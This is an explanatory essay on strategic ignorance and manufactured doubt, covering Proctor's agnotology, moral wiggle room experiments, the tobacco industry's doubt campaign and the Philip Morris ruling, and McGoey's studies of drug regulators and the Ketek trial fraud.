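# Strategic ignorance in institutions: Linsey McGoey, Robert Proctor and the study of manufactured doubt

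## What strategic ignorance means, and how it differs from a person's choice not to know

In sociology, strategic ignorance is the use people and institutions make of what they or others do not know. Linsey McGoey, who introduced the term to the discipline, describes it in an interview with New Humanist as the ability to exploit the unknowns in a situation to gain or keep power. A related field, agnotology, studies how ignorance arises and why it persists. The historian of science Robert Proctor founded it, largely through work on the tobacco industry. Scholars of both subjects treat ignorance as something people often produce and maintain, whereas older accounts of science treated it only as a gap that research had yet to fill.

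Britain's phone-hacking scandal of 2011 is a simple example. Journalists at the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had listened to other people's voicemail. Rupert Murdoch, who headed the paper's ultimate parent company, News Corporation, said that he had known nothing about the crimes. That may be true, since the head of a large group does not know most of what its staff do. His denial would also be consistent with three other possibilities, though it is not evidence for any of them. If executives had known of the hacking and kept it from the police, that would have been concealment, in which an institution knows of a harm and keeps the knowledge from others. If the company had tried to make the public unsure how far the hacking went, that would have been manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that someone spreads on purpose about a finding that threatens a product or policy. If managers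 had arranged for bad news not to reach them, so that they could truthfully say they had not known, that would have been avoidance.

The distinction matters because each act leaves different traces. Concealment requires that somebody in the institution knew, so a dated memo or test result can prove it. Doubt needs an audience, and the advertisements and commissioned articles that carry it are public even when the plan behind them is not. Avoidance leaves very little, because the study never took place and nobody wrote the memo. McGoey admits as much to New Humanist: nobody knows how often strategic ignorance works, since the most successful cases never come to light. She is probably right, but the point is a dangerous one to lean on, because it can turn missing evidence into proof. A charge of avoidance needs some sign of a decision not to look, such as a cancelled inquiry or an instruction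 to keep something off paper. (Courts have their own answer to avoidance, the doctrine of wilful blindness, which can treat a person who deliberately avoided knowledge of wrongdoing as having had it.)

### Proctor's three kinds of ignorance

In the opening chapter of the collection *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008), Proctor divides ignorance into three kinds, though he calls the division somewhat arbitrary.

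Ignorance as a native state is whatever nobody has found out yet. Proctor's example is time before the Big Bang. No one is to blame for this kind of ignorance, and scientists tend to like it because it gives them questions to study.

Ignorance as selective choice arises when people look in one place and therefore not in another. Londa Schiebinger, Proctor's co-editor, studied the plants that European ships brought home from the colonies. These included the potato and the source of quinine, which treats malaria. Knowledge of the peacock flower, which women in the West Indies used to end pregnancies, was not brought back in the same way, because European governments wanted larger populations and had no interest in it. Proctor thinks it possible that nobody decided to suppress this knowledge and that neglect was enough for it to be lost. Once knowledge has dropped out of use, it can stay lost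 without anyone working to suppress it.

Proctor calls ignorance a strategic ploy when someone deliberately creates or maintains it. His main example is the tobacco companies' campaign to keep the dangers of smoking in doubt, but he also discusses military secrecy. During the Second World War, researchers discovered long magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which helped navies find submarines. The stripes were also strong evidence for continental drift. Governments kept the discovery classified until the 1950s, and Proctor argues that geologists could otherwise have accepted the theory years earlier.

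Concealment and manufactured doubt both count as strategic ploys. Avoidance is harder to classify, because a company that never pays for a study of its product's risks looks just like one that had other priorities. Only the reason for the decision distinguishes a ploy from ordinary selection.

Deliberate ignorance is not always bad. Proctor uses "virtuous ignorance" for limits on knowledge that people have good reason to want. The right to privacy, for example, requires police to get a warrant before they search. Courts keep jurors from learning things that might bias them, although before the seventeenth century jurors were supposed to know as much about the case as possible. Most archaeology journals refuse to publish artefacts without a documented origin, accepting a loss of knowledge to avoid rewarding looters. Few people would want everyone to have dangerous knowledge, such as how to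 torture people or build biological weapons.

The last example is awkward because governments defend military classification in the same terms, and Proctor also lists classification among the ploys. So it seems to matter more whether the rule is public, and whether the people who made it benefit from it, than whether somebody chose ignorance. A judge who keeps a fact from the jury does so under published rules and gains nothing from the verdict.

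### Where the two programmes came from

Social research on ignorance is older than either name. Wehling's *Why Science Does Not Know* (2021) traces it to the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that the training that lets scientists see some things stops them from seeing others. In 1985 the sociologist Michael Smithson proposed a social theory of ignorance, reasoning that if society shapes what counts as knowledge, it must also shape what stays unknown. Smithson recalls in ANU Reporter's *Rethinking what we think we know about ignorance* (2026) that his early work "just sat there" and that other disciplines began to take it up only in the early 2000s.

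According to Proctor, the linguist Iain Boal coined the word "agnotology" at his request in the spring of 1992. It first appeared in print in 1995, in Proctor's book *Cancer Wars*, so sources give either date. McGoey dates her definition of strategic ignorance to a 2007 academic article. Her evidence came from drug regulators, and she set out the wider argument in *The Unknowers* (2019). There she also distinguishes micro-ignorance, a single act of ignoring, from macro-ignorance, the lasting blind spots that such acts build up.

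### The moral wiggle room experiments

Psychologists and economists usually study a narrower idea, deliberate ignorance. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel define it as a conscious choice, by a person or a group, not to seek or use information. They are most interested in cases where the information would be easy to get and very useful, as the legal scholar Kornhauser notes in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*. His standard example is a woman whose relative has Huntington's disease and who decides not to find out whether she carries the gene, to spare herself distress. The experiments most relevant to institutions study a less sympathetic motive, avoiding the sacrifice involved in treating someone else fairly.

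The best-known experiment is by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. Two strangers are paired anonymously and play once. One of them, the "dictator", picks option A or option B, and the other, the recipient, has no say. In the baseline version, A pays the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while B pays each of them $5. The fair option therefore costs the dictator a dollar. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of dictators chose it.

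In the "hidden information" version the dictator still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but does not know what the recipient gets. There are two possible payoff tables, each with a probability of one half:

| | Interests conflict (dictator / recipient) | Interests align (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The dictator can click a button, free, to find out which table applies. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Among dictators who clicked and found that interests conflicted, only 25% chose A.

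A dictator who has not looked has no reason to choose B, because both options give the recipient $3 on average and A pays the dictator a dollar more. A dictator who looks, and then always picks the better option for the recipient, earns $5.50 on average and leaves the recipient $5. Compared with that, staying ignorant and taking A gives the dictator 50 cents more on average and the recipient $2 less.

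Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that much apparent fairness is "illusory" because people act fairly when the situation is clear but take an excuse not to when they find one. The result counts against theories in which people simply prefer fair outcomes, since anyone with that preference would click the button. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest a milder reading, in which some dictators may sincerely believe that fairness demands a sacrifice only from people who know their choice will hurt someone. Some dictators would leave the button unclicked on either reading, so the main figures alone cannot show which is correct.

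Many studies have replicated the effect, though its size varies. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, confirmed it under double-blind conditions. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu and colleagues (2023) pooled 56 treatment effects from what Big Think reports were 22 studies, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with conditions in which everyone received the information. Vu and colleagues found this pattern consistent with people seeking excuses that protect their self-image.

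Newer work shows how much the results depend on the experiment's design. The research plan *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Lind and colleagues in which 78% of dictators chose to look, and the option of ignorance made no significant difference to selfishness. In 2022 the plan's research team ran the game online with 116 pairs, after losing about half their recruits between sign-up and play, and got a difference in the expected direction that was not statistically significant (p = .148). They then changed the software, added attention checks and put the decision to look on the same screen as the choice between A and B. The replication then succeeded, according to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register of economics trials. In the main study, which Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025) published as *Unwillingly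 Informed*, moving the two decisions onto separate screens cut the share choosing ignorance by more than half. They also let a third participant force the facts on dictators who had avoided them, and most of those dictators then changed their choice to the recipient's benefit, even at a cost to themselves. That is good evidence that ignorance had made it easier for them to choose selfishly. But if screen layout can halve the rate of ignorance, the 40% figure is an average across designs rather than a fixed human tendency.

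Individuals conceal things too. In an experiment that Spiekermann also describes, Ockenfels and Werner had 701 members of the public divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with recipients through the website of a German newspaper. When recipients would not learn the original sum, 7.6% of the people dividing the money gave exactly €500 out of the €3,000, which would look like an even split of €1,000. Only 2.6% did so when recipients would learn the sum. The people who did this knew all the facts themselves and used the recipients' ignorance.

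### What an institution can do that a lone chooser cannot

In the wiggle room game, the same person turns down the information, makes the choice without it and keeps the extra dollar. An institution can divide these roles among different people. Kornhauser's example is the double-blind drug trial, in which the experimenter decides that doctors, patients and data analysts will not know who is getting the drug. He concludes that collective ignorance is largely a matter of how a group distributes information and the authority to decide. A company can misuse the same separation, so that staff know of a hazard while the directors who could act on it do not. Whether the company knew then has no single answer. There may also be nobody in the chain who made the choice that Dana, Weber and Kuang measured, since a manager who leaves a detail out of a report may only be trying to keep it short.

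Institutions also set the rules for what is studied and which records are kept. Funding alone can shape research, as in Proctor's example of the American military, which heavily funded carbon-14 research as part of nuclear work but neglected the analysis of oxygen isotopes. After a legal settlement in 1998 put tens of millions of internal tobacco documents on the internet, many companies revised their document retention policies, and many later adopted rules for deleting email, on the theory that they could not be harmed by what they did not know. This can backfire, since plaintiffs have used missing records to allege destruction of evidence. The screen-layout result showed that a small change in how a choice appears moved many people towards or away from the facts, and the people who design an organisation's forms may have a similar influence.

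Finally, institutions can keep people outside them ignorant through classification and trade secrets, or by stopping an inquiry. In New Humanist, McGoey gives the example of Tony Blair, who as prime minister pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms company BAE Systems. She attributes this to fear of embarrassment, while the government cited national security. Halting the investigation denied the public the chance to learn what investigators would have found, a power over other people's knowledge that participants playing the dictator in laboratory experiments don't have.

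McGoey mainly objects that the psychological definition of strategic ignorance, a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts, leaves out power. She argues that some groups are far better placed than others to keep facts from circulating and to make their own avoidance look legitimate. She adds that behavioural scientists who have recently taken up the subject mostly ignore the sociologists and philosophers who studied it earlier.

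Experimenters can reasonably reply that institutions act through individuals, and that case studies rarely show why an individual failed to ask. An experiment can hold other conditions constant and separate excuse-seeking from confusion or indifference. It can also begin to show how private motives combine. The 2023 research plan cites a laboratory market set up by Soraperra and colleagues, in which advisers held the morally relevant facts. About a quarter of decision-makers sought out advisers who would suppress those facts, and competition between advisers did little to reduce ignorance. A firm that hires incurious auditors would be doing something similar.

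The reply is most convincing for avoidance. It is much weaker for ignorance that an institution imposes on others, and there McGoey's objection seems right, because the motives of the people kept uninformed don't explain why they don't know. Her own definition, by contrast, is too broad, since it covers both a suppressed test result and a halted inquiry. Without the distinction between concealment, doubt and avoidance, a critic can't tell from it what they would have to prove.

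The experiments also cannot show a good deal about organisations. The dictators risk a dollar, once, and have no boss, career or legal department to consider. They can learn the facts with one click, whereas a company may have to pay for years of research to learn whether its product does harm, so it might decline to look just to save money. Some research is moving closer to real organisations. Koh's *Shared Responsibilities for Inconvenient Information* compares people who decide alone with groups of three and examines how responsibility and information are shared within the group, though these groups still have no archive and no regulator. Experimenters also always know what the dictator declined to learn, because they supplied the information. Anyone who studies a company has to work this out from outside, usually from papers the company never meant to publish.

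## Company documents: how tobacco firms manufactured doubt

The tobacco companies' internal papers became public through a leak and lawsuits. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of confidential papers from the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and sent one set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave them to the university library. The company sued to have them removed and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, which grew out of that gift. Lawsuits by American states then led to the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which forced the companies to put their internal papers online. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents, so Proctor's figure of "tens of millions" is probably a count of pages.

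Because the papers are dated and were written for colleagues, historians can compare what a company's executives told each other with what the company told the public in the same year. But the collection has gaps, since a federal judge later found that the companies had also destroyed documents.

### The campaign

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed cancers, and national newspapers covered the story. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which relies on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed in December 1953 to use science to fight the scientific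 evidence against smoking.

The tobacco companies' first public step was the "Frank Statement", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers in 1954 that announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. (Proctor's chapter in Proctor and Schiebinger calls it a "Council" from the start, but the companies renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research only in 1964, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.) The committee spent hundreds of millions of dollars over its lifetime, mostly on basic biochemistry, and very little of the work concerned smoking. Proctor calls it decoy research, because paying for it let the companies say that they were studying the problem, and later let their lawyers say so in court.

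Decoy research could be good science. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The link is real, but it was also useful to anyone who wanted to draw attention away from smoking as a cause.

In 1958 the companies set up the Tobacco Institute as their lobbying arm. It mailed a newsletter, *Tobacco and Health Report*, to hundreds of thousands of doctors, and to journalists and officials. Articles from 1963 and 1964 included "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men" and "28 Reasons for Doubting Cigarette-Cancer Link". One company, Lorillard, sent a free popular science magazine to 1.4 million people every two weeks. Proctor considers the magazine one of the best of the decade. Each issue carried advertisements for Kent cigarettes. Lorillard described the Kent filter, which had contained a form of asbestos for a time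 in the 1950s, as "completely harmless".

The companies also set a standard of proof that no study could meet. They dismissed surveys of smokers as mere statistics and said that animal experiments did not reflect the human condition. When tar caused tumours in mice, they admitted only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". Only an experiment on people would have satisfied them, and no scientist could ethically run one. The epidemiologist Richard Peto answers that researchers could establish that cigarettes caused cancer without knowing the biochemical mechanism.

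Two internal papers show that people in the industry understood the strategy this way. The phrase "doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson document. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* catalogues it as nine pages of meeting material. One objective in related pages was to expose a "nefarious attack against the cigarette". The writers sound aggrieved, and some may have believed that the critics were wrong. So although the phrase is strong evidence of a plan to spread doubt, it does not by itself prove that they knew the doubt was unfounded.

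The other paper is a memo from Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute to its president, Horace Kornegay. It dates from 1 May 1972, the date given on the copy reproduced in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* and in a description of the memo that SourceWatch quotes. Proctor gives the same date in an endnote but 1971 in his main text. Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought the strategy brilliant but too defensive, and proposed a new publicity campaign to go on the attack.

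### Everyone knew, and no one had proved it

Panzer named litigation as one of the three fronts on which the strategy worked. When sick smokers sued, the companies relied on two arguments. Proctor summed them up at a 2007 symposium as "everyone knew but no one had proof", according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

The first argument is a defence against the charge that a company failed to warn its customers. If everyone already knew that cigarettes were dangerous, a warning would have told them nothing new, and smokers had only themselves to blame. The second is a defence against the charge that the company lied. If scientists really had not settled the question, the company was not lying when it said the question was open. The two arguments seem to contradict each other, but defence experts reconciled them by separating popular belief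 from scientific knowledge, since people could believe that smoking was dangerous before scientists had confirmed it.

Each argument leaves out what the companies did. They had told the public for years that the danger was unproven, and they had paid for some of the scientific disagreement that their experts described in court. Proctor complains that a historian asked only about the "state of the art" will overlook the "state of the deception".

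Tobacco companies hired historians to show, from old news clippings, that the public had long been aware of the risks, and this defence has succeeded in court (Callard 2015). By 2005 at least 36 academic historians had testified for the industry and three against it. Proctor was one of the three, so he took part in the dispute he writes about, though readers can check the documents he cites. He also describes Project Cosmic, which Philip Morris launched in 1987 to build a network of scientists and historians who would write about the history of drug use. One grantee received nearly $500,000. Another published an article on early tobacco controversies in a leading journal of medical history without mentioning the company's funding.

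Courts have not always accepted the historians' evidence. In a class action by Quebec smokers, the companies' experts argued that the public had known of the dangers since dates ranging from 1954 to the mid-1960s. The trial blog entry *Day 149* (2013) records that Raymond Duch, a political scientist who testified for two of the companies, chose 1954. The judge largely rejected the evidence of two of the experts, Flaherty and Lacoursière, according to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of court cases.

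### What the court found in *United States v. Philip Morris*

The fullest legal examination of the documents came from a lawsuit the federal government filed in 1999 against the main manufacturers and their trade bodies. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found the companies liable for civil racketeering. Her opinion runs to 1,682 pages, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. An appeals court upheld her findings in part, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

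Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking. She concluded that before 1964 they had recognised internally the growing evidence that it causes serious harm. The evidence that they knew this is in their own papers.

Kessler also found that in the 1950s the companies began a joint campaign to deny and distort the link between smoking and disease, although their internal papers recognised it. This charge is stronger than Panzer's memo alone supports, because it combines what the companies said in public with what they knew at the time. She found that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, and that the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the American government's first on smoking, represented one. A scientist could therefore have honestly doubted the link in 1955, but a company that had privately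 recognised the evidence had much less excuse for doing so.

Avoidance is harder to prove, even with millions of documents. Kessler wrote that the companies "suppressed research", as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. That could mean burying a result, which is concealment, or ending a project before it produced one, which may be avoidance. The best sign of avoidance is the lawyers' role in research. Kessler described research that executives and lawyers directed jointly, including "special projects" and accounts that lawyers controlled. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1995, had already analyzed leaked papers on this subject. A lawyer who chooses studies with future lawsuits in mind has a reason to reject any that might help a plaintiff. According to Proctor, the industry's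 lawyers privately described its efforts as a form of "studied ignorance".

The government did not prove its allegation that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. This charge concerned a product rather than a study, but it was difficult to prove for the same reason as a charge of avoiding research, because both require proof of why a company did not do something.

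### Whether people believed it

Kessler's findings cover what the companies knew and did, not whether their campaign changed anyone's mind. The usual evidence on that question is a Harris poll from October 1966, more than two years after the U.S. Surgeon General's first report. According to the Surgeon General's 2014 report, *The Health Consequences of Smoking*, only 40% of Americans in the poll called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, 27% called it a minor cause, and a third said that science had not yet determined the relation.

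The wording of the question matters a great deal, however. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018), which collects decades of surveys, puts the Harris figure for "major cause" at 36%. The 40% seems to come from leaving out people with no opinion. In a federal survey in the spring of 1966, 66% said smoking was "definitely" or "probably" a major cause, when the other choices were "probably not" and "definitely not". One of the choices in the Harris poll was the industry's own position, that science could not yet tell, and 29% chose it.

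Duch is the same political scientist who testified in Quebec, but his figures agree with Gallup's own summary of its polls. They also weaken the claim that everyone knew. In two Gallup polls in 1954, 82% and 90% of Americans said they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed that smoking was one of the causes. The industry was trying to keep people who had heard the claim from accepting it. The share who believed it was 50% in the summer of 1957 and 47% in 1962. It rose to 62% in March 1964, just after the Surgeon General's report, and to 81% by 1977.

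A successful campaign would produce this pattern, but belief might have stalled without one. In the early 1960s more than half of young and middle-aged men smoked, and smokers had their own reasons to welcome doubt, much like the dictators who chose not to click the button. Celebrities and doctors appeared in cigarette advertisements, and the Surgeon General's committee met with ashtrays on the table. But from 1967 broadcasters had to give free airtime to antismoking messages, and several studies found that smoking fell sharply, then rebounded when the messages went off the air in 1971.

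Researchers would need a similar country without the campaign to isolate its effect. Canada is unsuitable because Canadians saw much the same media. There is also evidence that people distrusted the industry. At Proctor's 2002 deposition, the companies' lawyers showed him an industry document from the 1970s suggesting that the public had far less confidence in tobacco companies than in medical groups. He paraphrases their argument as "yes, we lied, but nobody believed us".

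### A model of what doubt can do

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model that could run the same history with and without a propagandist. Its simulated scientists choose between option A, which is known to succeed half the time, and option B, which is in fact slightly better. The scientists know only that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In the tobacco case, preferring B stands for accepting the evidence against cigarettes.

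Each scientist begins with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to. Those who favour A use A, which produces no evidence about B. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical, with an average belief in B of 25%, and update in the same way on what they hear from some or all of the scientists.

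The propagandist sees every result and can reach every policymaker. He has two strategies, and neither involves falsifying anything. In *selective sharing*, he passes on only the independent scientists' results that favour A. In *biased production*, he pays for his own tests of B, runs them properly and publishes only the results that count against B.

If B succeeds 55% of the time, a study of 10 trials will show fewer than five successes about 26% of the time by chance. A study of 100 trials will show fewer than 50 successes only about 13% of the time. Scientists who split 200 trials into twenty studies of 10 will therefore give the propagandist about five results to publicise, while two studies of 100 will usually give him none.

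The effect on a policymaker follows from Bayes' rule. Since B's success rate is either 55% or 45%, every reported success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 11/9, and every failure multiplies them by 9/11. Suppose that the twenty small studies produce 110 successes in all, as they would on average, and that five of them show four successes out of ten. A policymaker who begins at 25% would end the round as follows:

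| What the policymaker hears | Belief in B afterwards |
|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 95% |
| All 20, plus the five unfavourable ones again from the propagandist | 71% |
| Ten typical studies (55 successes in 100), plus the five unfavourable ones | 25% |
| Only the five unfavourable ones | 4% |

In the third row, the scientists and the propagandist cancel out exactly. Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war, in which a long scientific debate helped whichever side was already winning. Over a wide range of settings, they found that policymakers became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists correctly concluded that B was. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger and when B's advantage was greater.

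Under biased production, more independent scientists always help policymakers, because they add honest results. Under selective sharing, they often make matters worse if policymakers still listen to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist has more chance results to pick from. A propagandist who pays for his own research should divide it as finely as possible. With money for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the roughly 450 failures. Selective sharing is cheaper and harder to detect, and Weatherall and colleagues found it more effective in many cases. They also modelled a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. This "fair" reporting slowed policymakers' progress towards the truth but did not reverse it.

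The model depends on some strong assumptions. Policymakers treat every result as if no one had selected it. They can also count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist, and the propagandist had less influence when Weatherall and colleagues removed this feature. The main results exclude runs in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong answer. The model also leaves out advertising and addiction. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that modelling alone cannot establish what happened with tobacco, but they argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reason to think the campaign was an important cause of delay.

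That seems right about the direction of the effect, but we can't use the model to estimate its size. The model also doesn't fit the history well, because the propagandist does best when the true difference is small, and smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over. It may fit second-hand smoke better, where the risk to each person is much smaller. In the 1980s, a leading objective at Philip Morris was to "maintain doubt on the scientific front" about second-hand smoke. For lung cancer, the industry probably relied less on stray results than on its impossible standard of proof, which the model leaves out.

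### Honest dissent

If sound studies can serve a campaign of doubt, critics may start to treat anyone who publishes an inconvenient result as part of one. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann raise this worry in *The Fight against Doubt* (2018). They argue that nobody can reliably tell harmful dissent from legitimate dissent, and that attempts to discredit dissenters may silence criticism that science needs. They recommend putting more effort into making scientific institutions worthy of trust.

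The content of a criticism cannot by itself show whether it is manufactured doubt. Philip Morris used front organisations to help pass American laws in 1998 and 2000 that gave outsiders access to the raw data behind federally funded research. Companies wanted the data to look for flaws in studies of tobacco's harms, but honest reviewers look for flaws too, and many scientists favour open data.

One reply is that the charge of manufacturing doubt should fall on the campaign and not on the scientist. Hueper did nothing wrong by studying asbestos. The companies were wrong to use his work as they did, and nobody needs to question his sincerity to establish that. Another reply is that the tobacco case rested on the gap between what the companies recognised in private and what they said in public, not on their being wrong about the science. That charge does not apply to an honest dissenter, who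 says the same thing in both places.

These replies are convincing for tobacco because the companies' internal documents are public. They help much less when nobody outside an industry has seen its internal papers, because a critic then has to infer the motive from the funding or from the weakness of the argument. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's worry is strongest in such cases, and it grows as the field moves beyond tobacco, since most of the institutions that agnotologists might want to study have never had to publish their internal papers. Proctor's 2008 chapter already drew parallels with lead, asbestos and global warming, and he and Schiebinger have since edited a second collection, *Ignorance Unmasked* (2025).

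## Interviews and inquiries: McGoey on drug regulators and The Unknowers

McGoey had no archive like the tobacco papers when she began to study regulators, so she interviewed people and read official records. Her doctoral research was about selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), antidepressants such as Prozac, and the dispute over whether they made some users suicidal or violent. *The value of ignorance* (McGoey, 2007) draws on archives, official texts and interviews with British policymakers and clinicians. In *Profitable failure*, about the same drugs, McGoey (2010) mentions more than 20 in-depth interviews. She spoke to Kent Woods, head of Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and to Michael Shooter, former president of the Royal College of Psychiatrists. She also read the records of British and American inquiries and attended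 psychiatrists' meetings.

### The will to ignorance

McGoey interviewed the MHRA's expert advisers and concluded that regulators had used ignorance to escape liability for not disclosing the drugs' adverse effects when they first learned of them. A regulator that warns the public invites people to ask when it found out. If it found out years ago, the warning is also an admission that it delayed, so its staff have a reason to go on calling the evidence unclear. McGoey calls this a "will to ignorance", a phrase from Nietzsche, and argues that it can stop a regulator from doing its job.

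Regulators concealed a harm if they knew of it and didn't disclose it. It is harder to tell whether they were manufacturing doubt if they later called the evidence uncertain, because the antidepressant trials were hard to interpret and they may have been right. McGoey describes a public debate in London in 2008 at which the psychologist Irving Kirsch argued that the drugs beat placebo by only 1.8 points on a standard depression scale, less than the three points the British health service's advisory body looked for. His opponent Guy Goodwin, an Oxford psychiatrist, agreed that the trials were flawed. He said investigators had a financial motive to enrol many patients and might exaggerate how depressed the patients were. McGoey argues that people on both sides treated the flaws as a reason to refine the trials, so the failures of the method added to its authority.

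Interviews are good evidence of how insiders explain a silence, but weaker evidence of what an official knew on a particular date, since someone looking back has the same reason to plead ignorance as the agency did at the time. McGoey also found policymakers in the health service who could not get the trial data they needed to write treatment guidelines, so their ignorance was not a choice. Her next major case was a drug whose history American congressional investigators had documented with internal emails.

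### Ketek

Ketek was an antibiotic made by Aventis, which became part of Sanofi-Aventis in 2004. In April 2001, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered it for pneumonia, bronchitis and sinusitis. Worried by two serious liver reactions in patients who had taken it, they asked for safety data from many more people. That June, the FDA requested a large trial in ordinary medical practice.

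Aventis designed the trial, Study 3014, to detect reactions as rare as one in 4,000. If 12,000 people take a drug with that risk, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (3,999/4,000)^12,000, or about 95%. But this calculation holds only if the patients exist and their doctors report what happens to them, because an invented patient can't develop liver damage.

According to the Senate Finance Committee (2006), Aventis enrolled more than 24,000 patients at 1,824 sites in under four months, although its plan had allowed five to eight. It paid doctors $400 per patient, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek* (2008). The plan recommended four to 50 patients per site, but Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407, which at that rate would have brought her about $163,000. She enrolled her own staff and people who had come to her clinic to lose weight,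 and she made up some patients. She reported no adverse events among her first 100 patients until PPD, the contractor monitoring the trial, confronted her. She later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 57-month prison sentence.

The committee's letters to the FDA show how much the agency's staff knew before its advisers met again:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | An FDA inspector finds possible crimes at Kirkman-Campbell's clinic, and the agency's criminal investigators take up the case. |
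| 14 November 2002 | An investigator tells the staff reviewing Ketek that she probably falsified much of her data, and that someone at Aventis may have known. |
| 19 November 2002 | A project manager writes that the review division has decided to remove her data. |
| December 2002 | Inspectors find violations at the second-largest site. Reviewers count 72 sites with more than 50 patients. |
| 2 January 2003 | The team leader asks how much to tell the advisers. The office director replies that spending time on the issues would not be "productive". |
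| 8 January 2003 | The FDA presents the study, with Kirkman-Campbell's data still in it. The advisers vote 11–1 for approval for pneumonia and sinusitis, and 8–4 for bronchitis. |

Some reviewers had also compared enrolment with census figures. At nine of the 30 sites with 80 or more patients, doctors had enrolled at least 1% of the town's adults. For some of those figures to be real, nearly everyone who saw a doctor for a respiratory infection would have had to join the trial.

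After the vote, the FDA asked Aventis for more information and inspected five more sites. In March 2004, its inspectors concluded that nobody could be confident in the data from any site. One week later, the agency approved Ketek for all three conditions. It relied mainly on reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2007). These reports covered more than four million prescriptions, but doctors often fail to report side effects. In early figures, Germany had 47.9 patients with reported reactions per 100,000 prescriptions and Italy had 12.5. One reviewer thought weaker surveillance in Italy might explain the gap. None of the FDA staff the committee asked could name another new antibiotic that the agency had approved mainly on such evidence.

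In July 2003, the lead criminal investigator proposed a small task force to inspect every site with 100 or more patients and find out whether Aventis had known of fraud, but nobody formed one. His superiors said they had passed the idea to the drug reviewers, but a director on the reviewing side said further investigation was the criminal office's decision. The head of the inspection division asked, "Who would do the work?" and called investigating companies a "losing game".

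By April 2006, the FDA had received reports of 12 cases of liver failure and four deaths in patients taking Ketek, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Such reports do not by themselves prove that the drug caused the harm. In February 2007, the agency withdrew Ketek's approval for sinusitis and bronchitis and strengthened the warnings for pneumonia patients.

### What the company and the FDA said

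Ann Marie Cisneros, who had worked for PPD, told Congress that both PPD and Aventis knew of the fraud (Reymond, 2007, *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'*). Sanofi-Aventis replied that it had been "unaware at the time" that apparent deviations at the site reflected fraud, and that Aventis had acted in good faith (MM+M). Douglas Loveland, an FDA investigator, called the company's handling of the study "a catastrophic failure" but did not say that Aventis knew the results were false (Health Care Renewal, 2008, *catastrophic failure more on ketek*).

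The company's defence depends on the difference between irregularities and fraud. Aventis told the FDA in December 2002 that it had ended Kirkman-Campbell's participation when it learned of irregularities, but it had still submitted her data. In October 2007, the FDA sent the company a warning letter, partly for failing to adequately investigate allegations of fraud at her site. That looks more like avoidance than concealment, since a company that suspects fraud and doesn't investigate can keep saying it knew only of irregularities.

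According to The Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*, FDA officials mainly argued that they had not relied on the fraudulent study to approve Ketek, and that they had kept its problems from the advisers to protect a criminal investigation. They said they had checked the study only for findings that might count against the drug. The agency also told the Senate committee that it did not routinely discuss data integrity with advisers. Its managers pointed out that they had inspected eight sites, when they normally inspected only one or two per trial.

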